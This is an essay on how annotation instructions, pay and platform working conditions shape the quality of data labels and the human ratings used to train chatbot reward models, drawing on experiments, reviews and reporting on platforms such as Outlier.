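In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) measured how many labelling mistakes vague instructions cause. They gave 307 people from the platform Prolific the same pictures to label, varied the instructions and the pay, and counted the mistakes. They later discussed the policy implications in a commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux et al., 2025).

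Each participant looked at the same 100 photographs of building entrances, with no time limit, and marked each one as barrier-free or not for a person in a wheelchair. One of the researchers had already labelled the pictures, half of them as barrier-free. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three instructions:

- Rules: the entrance must have no steps, though a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm is acceptable, and any ramp must have a handrail.
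- Incomplete rules: the entrance must have no steps, except a small doorstep or kerb where "technically necessary", and any ramp must be safe and easy to use. This version left out the 2 cm limit and the handrail.
- A standard, which is a lawyer's term for a norm that leaves the details to whoever applies it: wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help.

The researchers also offered some participants in each group a £3 bonus. They checked ten of each person's answers at random and paid the bonus if at least eight were right.

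| | Rules | Incomplete rules | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85.6% | 76.8% | 74.9% |
| Participants who said the instructions "helped a lot" | 56% | 40% | 43% |
| Pictures the average participant had trouble with | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Full rules cut the error rate from about 25% to 14%. The bonus had a much smaller effect, with participants who could earn it getting 80.1% right, against 78.2% for the others. Of the three instruction groups, only the one with full rules showed a statistically significant difference from the bonus. Participants with both the rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7% (the abstract gives 87.5%). If the groups were about the same size, those with the rules alone got roughly 84.5%.

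Participants who could earn the bonus also spent 27% longer on each picture, while those given the rules spent 15% longer than those given the standard. Spending more time was associated with higher accuracy mainly under the full rules, perhaps because extra care helps most when annotators know what to look for. In the researchers' statistical model, the instructions mattered about three times as much as a university education and six times as much as annotation experience. That fits Tubaro's evidence that bad labels don't necessarily come from unqualified workers.

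### What the experiment leaves untested

The accuracy figures measure agreement with the rules, because the researcher who labelled the pictures used the same rules. An annotator given the vague standard might see a gentle ramp without a handrail, reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage it, and be marked wrong. The incomplete rules, which also omitted the handrail, barely improved accuracy over the standard, so a few specific facts probably account for much of the gain from the full rules.

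Laux and colleagues reply that people with the full rules still made mistakes, that the rules were based on German building codes, and that accessibility should not depend on each annotator's own view. This is a good defence for entrances, but it would not suit the race categories that Miceli and Posada found, because clear rules would only have made annotators apply those categories more consistently.

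Participants were also more likely to mistake inaccessible entrances for barrier-free ones than the reverse. On inaccessible entrances, those given the standard were right only 60% of the time, against 76% for those given the rules, while every group did well on the accessible ones. A model trained on such labels could learn to overlook barriers. Voting would not necessarily remove the mistake, because so many annotators share it.

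The result is good evidence for one part of Tubaro's argument, that instructions affect labels. It is weaker evidence about pay, because a one-off bonus for accuracy is not a higher wage, and the paper is unclear about the basic pay. The instructions offered £4.50 an hour, but elsewhere the researchers say they paid £4.50 for the whole study, in which the labelling took under five minutes. At the hourly rate, the bonus would have been several times the basic pay for the labelling. If £4.50 covered the whole study, the bonus was two-thirds of the basic pay, which was already generous. Neither case is comparable to raising a worker's pay from US$1.22 an hour to a living wage.

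Participants lived in Europe or North America, and presumably few relied on a five-minute task to pay their rent. The experiment therefore could not test the effects of long-term insecurity, poor equipment or the fear of losing an account. It also did not test the effect of location, although the researchers suggest repeating it with people who know other kinds of buildings. They did not train a model on the labels, so the evidence on how labels affect models comes from other research.

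### Pay, speed and disagreement

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, reviewing 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that clients who select annotators for speed get lower quality overall. They also describe workers, especially in the Global South, who suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants because they fear not being paid. This matches what Miceli and Posada heard in Venezuela, but the two findings are not fully independent because Posada also co-wrote the review.

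Munir and colleagues find that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material, which seems to count against raising pay to fix the data. They attribute the difference to motivation, since volunteers care about the task and paid workers want to get through it. But elsewhere in the review they cite one of the same studies as evidence that people with direct experience of a subject do better than paid crowdworkers, so the volunteers may have known more. Even if motivation explains the gap, it doesn't follow that paying people less would improve their work, because most of the volunteers' advantage could come from being free to take their time.

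The review's main argument concerns disagreement among annotators, which clients usually treat as random error and remove by majority vote. But on questions such as whether a post is toxic, the annotators who are outvoted may be the people the post is aimed at. In one study that Munir and colleagues discuss, changing the make-up of the group whose judgements counted changed 14% of the toxicity decisions. In another, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech against their own racial group. The vote therefore determines whose view a model learns, and a client who hires different people can get different answers.

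Munir and colleagues sort findings into themes and do not pool them into an average effect, so a client cannot use the review to estimate how much extra spending would improve accuracy. They also advocate more pluralistic labelling. Some disagreement among annotators comes from carelessness, so a client who kept all of it would also keep careless mistakes.

### How ratings train a model

Disagreement is a bigger problem for human feedback, meaning people's ratings or rankings of a model's answers. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that raters read a prompt and rank several responses to it. The company then uses the rankings to retrain the model, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

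In the common version, the company first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would choose. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer A. If raters choose A three times out of four, training pushes A's score about 1.1 above B's. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. From that point, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, and it can score far more than they ever read.

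Suppose A is a short, correct answer and B is a long, wrong one, and 80% of careful raters prefer A. Suppose also that half the raters are too rushed to read properly. If the rushed raters choose at random, A still wins 65% of the time (half of 80% plus half of 50%), and the reward model still learns to prefer A, but less strongly. If they all pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, A wins only 40% of the time, and the reward model learns to give long, wrong answers the higher score. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of that 40% but wouldn't correct it.

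The difference between random error and systematic bias is the same as in the example of voting on dog pictures, but here the bias is harder to catch. A client can look at a picture of a wolf and see that the label "dog" is wrong. If an annotator rates an answer to someone asking how to tell a friend bad news, the client may have nothing to compare the rating with except other ratings.

### What changed after 2020

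In their 2020 paper, Tubaro and colleagues described two jobs that now look like forerunners of this work: correcting a voice assistant's transcripts, and scoring how well the output of a search engine or conversational agent matched a user's request. They classed both as verification.

They saw only narrow uses for reinforcement learning, which improves software by trial and error, using positive and negative signals. They wrote that its need for large amounts of data, long computing times and limited generality confined it to "specific domains such as games", where simulation can supply the data. Reward models made it usable for tasks that, unlike games, don't produce a score automatically, such as writing a letter of condolence. These models use a limited number of human ratings to learn to score any answer. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022.

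So Tubaro and colleagues underestimated the technique, but their error helps their larger argument. They also expected people to keep checking outputs whatever kind of learning was used, and companies now train models on those checks. Extending her argument about working conditions to these ratings is an inference, but a natural one, since the raters work through similar platforms and under similar pressures.

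### Haste, chatbots and false locations

People do this work on platforms such as Outlier, which Scale AI owns. According to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the European privacy organisation noyb, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, who write prompts and rank answers, among other tasks. noyb names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale AI's customers.

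A report by DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis for labour campaigns, draws on 35 interviews with European workers on Outlier. Carrer (2026) recounts in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* that the platform releases tasks in batches that many workers see at once, and whoever clicks first gets the task. Workers typically have about 20 minutes per task, and those who ran over had their pay halved. Waiting for the next batch is unpaid. One former worker said she finished each task as fast as she could so that others would not take the next one.

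The bonus in the Laux experiment rewarded accuracy, and annotators slowed down. Outlier's penalty encourages speed, so it probably makes raters read less closely. Measuring any damage would require repeating the experiment with pairs of chatbot answers and different time limits.

Some workers under pressure use a chatbot to make their judgements. Tech Policy Press describes people who classified posts for a Meta fact-checking project through the data company Appen. They earned about US$0.10 a post and had to classify 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and many turned to ChatGPT. If ten workers consult the same chatbot, they can all submit the same mistake, which then looks like independent agreement. If workers rated model responses this way, the client would be paying for human preferences but training its model on the chatbot's.

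The client may also be wrong about where the raters live. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts for AI training, with advertisements that show an Outlier dashboard. The buyers presumably want the work that Europeans get, much as some Venezuelans pose as Colombians. A company that wants to know which answers Germans find polite could be learning from someone who has never been to Germany. Outlier runs identity checks, which noyb considers invasive, but the trade in accounts suggests that they don't always work.

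### Can developers do without these raters?

Tubaro's argument would matter less if developers could avoid hurried, badly paid raters, and they now have three ways to try. They can have another model compare the answers. They can train on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code, which can be run against tests. Or they can pay experts, whose rates reach US$150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

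AI feedback is cheap, easy to scale up and unaffected by financial pressure. For a task such as checking whether a summary mentions every point in a list, a model may well do better than a person who has only 90 seconds. Munir and colleagues found AI feedback weaker where the judgement depends on culture or experience. In the studies they reviewed, models acting as judges tended to favour the viewpoint of managers over that of the people affected, and underestimated hostile remarks about disability. Using a single model as the judge also replaces many people's differing mistakes with one set of mistakes repeated throughout the data. Human checkers tend to accept plausible machine suggestions because disagreeing takes more work, and they can only check samples when the data runs to millions of items.

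Tasks that a program can check are a stronger answer to Tubaro. No rater's tiredness or accent affects whether a program passes a test, and a company can reuse the test indefinitely. But someone has to decide what to test, and people still write many of the problems and solutions. If a careless expert leaves out an important case, training will reward programs that fail on it, so one bad test can do more harm than one bad label. The method also helps little with tact, humour or comfort, where no program can settle which answer is better.

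Hiring experts addresses low pay, at least for the experts, and it also changes which instructions work well. Laux and colleagues note that a standard leaves room for specialised knowledge, so a doctor rating medical answers may benefit more from looser instructions than the people who judged doorsteps did. A rigid checklist keeps her from using some of the expertise the client is paying for.

High pay rates do not make the work secure, however. According to Bianet, coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists find work through Outlier, Mercor, Surge and similar platforms, but the companies treat them as expendable. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, reports Posada's argument in his book *Platform Extractivism* that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. Experts who could lose a project at any time have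 as little reason as other insecure workers to study the client's scoring guide.

Most educated raters don't seem to earn rates such as US$150 an hour either. Most of the people whom DiPLab and Reversing.Works interviewed had university degrees, and recruitment campaigns had promised them up to US$30 or US$40 an hour. They earned about €1,200 a month on average, 30% less than the local cost of living. At US$150 an hour, someone would make US$1,200 in an eight-hour day. A British rater in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* started on Outlier at US$15 an hour, a few cents above the minimum wage at the time. The European survey behind *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* also found that microworkers had trouble using their education to get better-paid online work.

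Thirty-five interviews cannot represent 900,000 people. DiPLab also worked with noyb on five privacy complaints against Scale AI in October 2026, so it is not a neutral observer. The complaints concern tracking and biometric checks, not the quality of ratings. Scale AI says it discloses its practices and contributors consent to them, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) noted in early November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

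### Is the need permanent?

Older kinds of data work have not disappeared. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, describes people labelling text, images, audio and video, and calls the work tedious and temporary. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that underpaid workers in Kenya train AI, moderate content and do the work behind sex chatbots. A DiPLab researcher told Polytechnique Insights that the group had expected ever larger models to bring more complex tasks, but that the changes it saw were of other kinds. The well-paid experts seem to be adding to the old workforce more than replacing it.

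So far, this supports the prediction that Tubaro, Casilli and Coville made in 2020. AI has improved enormously since then, and companies still pay people to make, label and check data. But six years of continued demand cannot establish that it will "always" exist. The 900,000 workers on Outlier are also weaker evidence of demand than they look, because that figure measures supply. If they compete for tasks and wait unpaid between batches, the platform has more workers than it has work for.

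Some of the three reasons behind the prediction have also held up better than others. Companies still need fresh data, though models now produce some of it. The cost argument, that companies will use people wherever they are cheaper than machines, has weakened the most, because a language model can now do much simple labelling for less than even a badly paid worker. The need for verification has held up best. A company that trains one model on another's judgements still has to check whether those judgements are good, and for questions of taste or harm it has no obvious way to do so without asking people. It may need far fewer people than before, but each person's haste or misunderstanding would then matter more.
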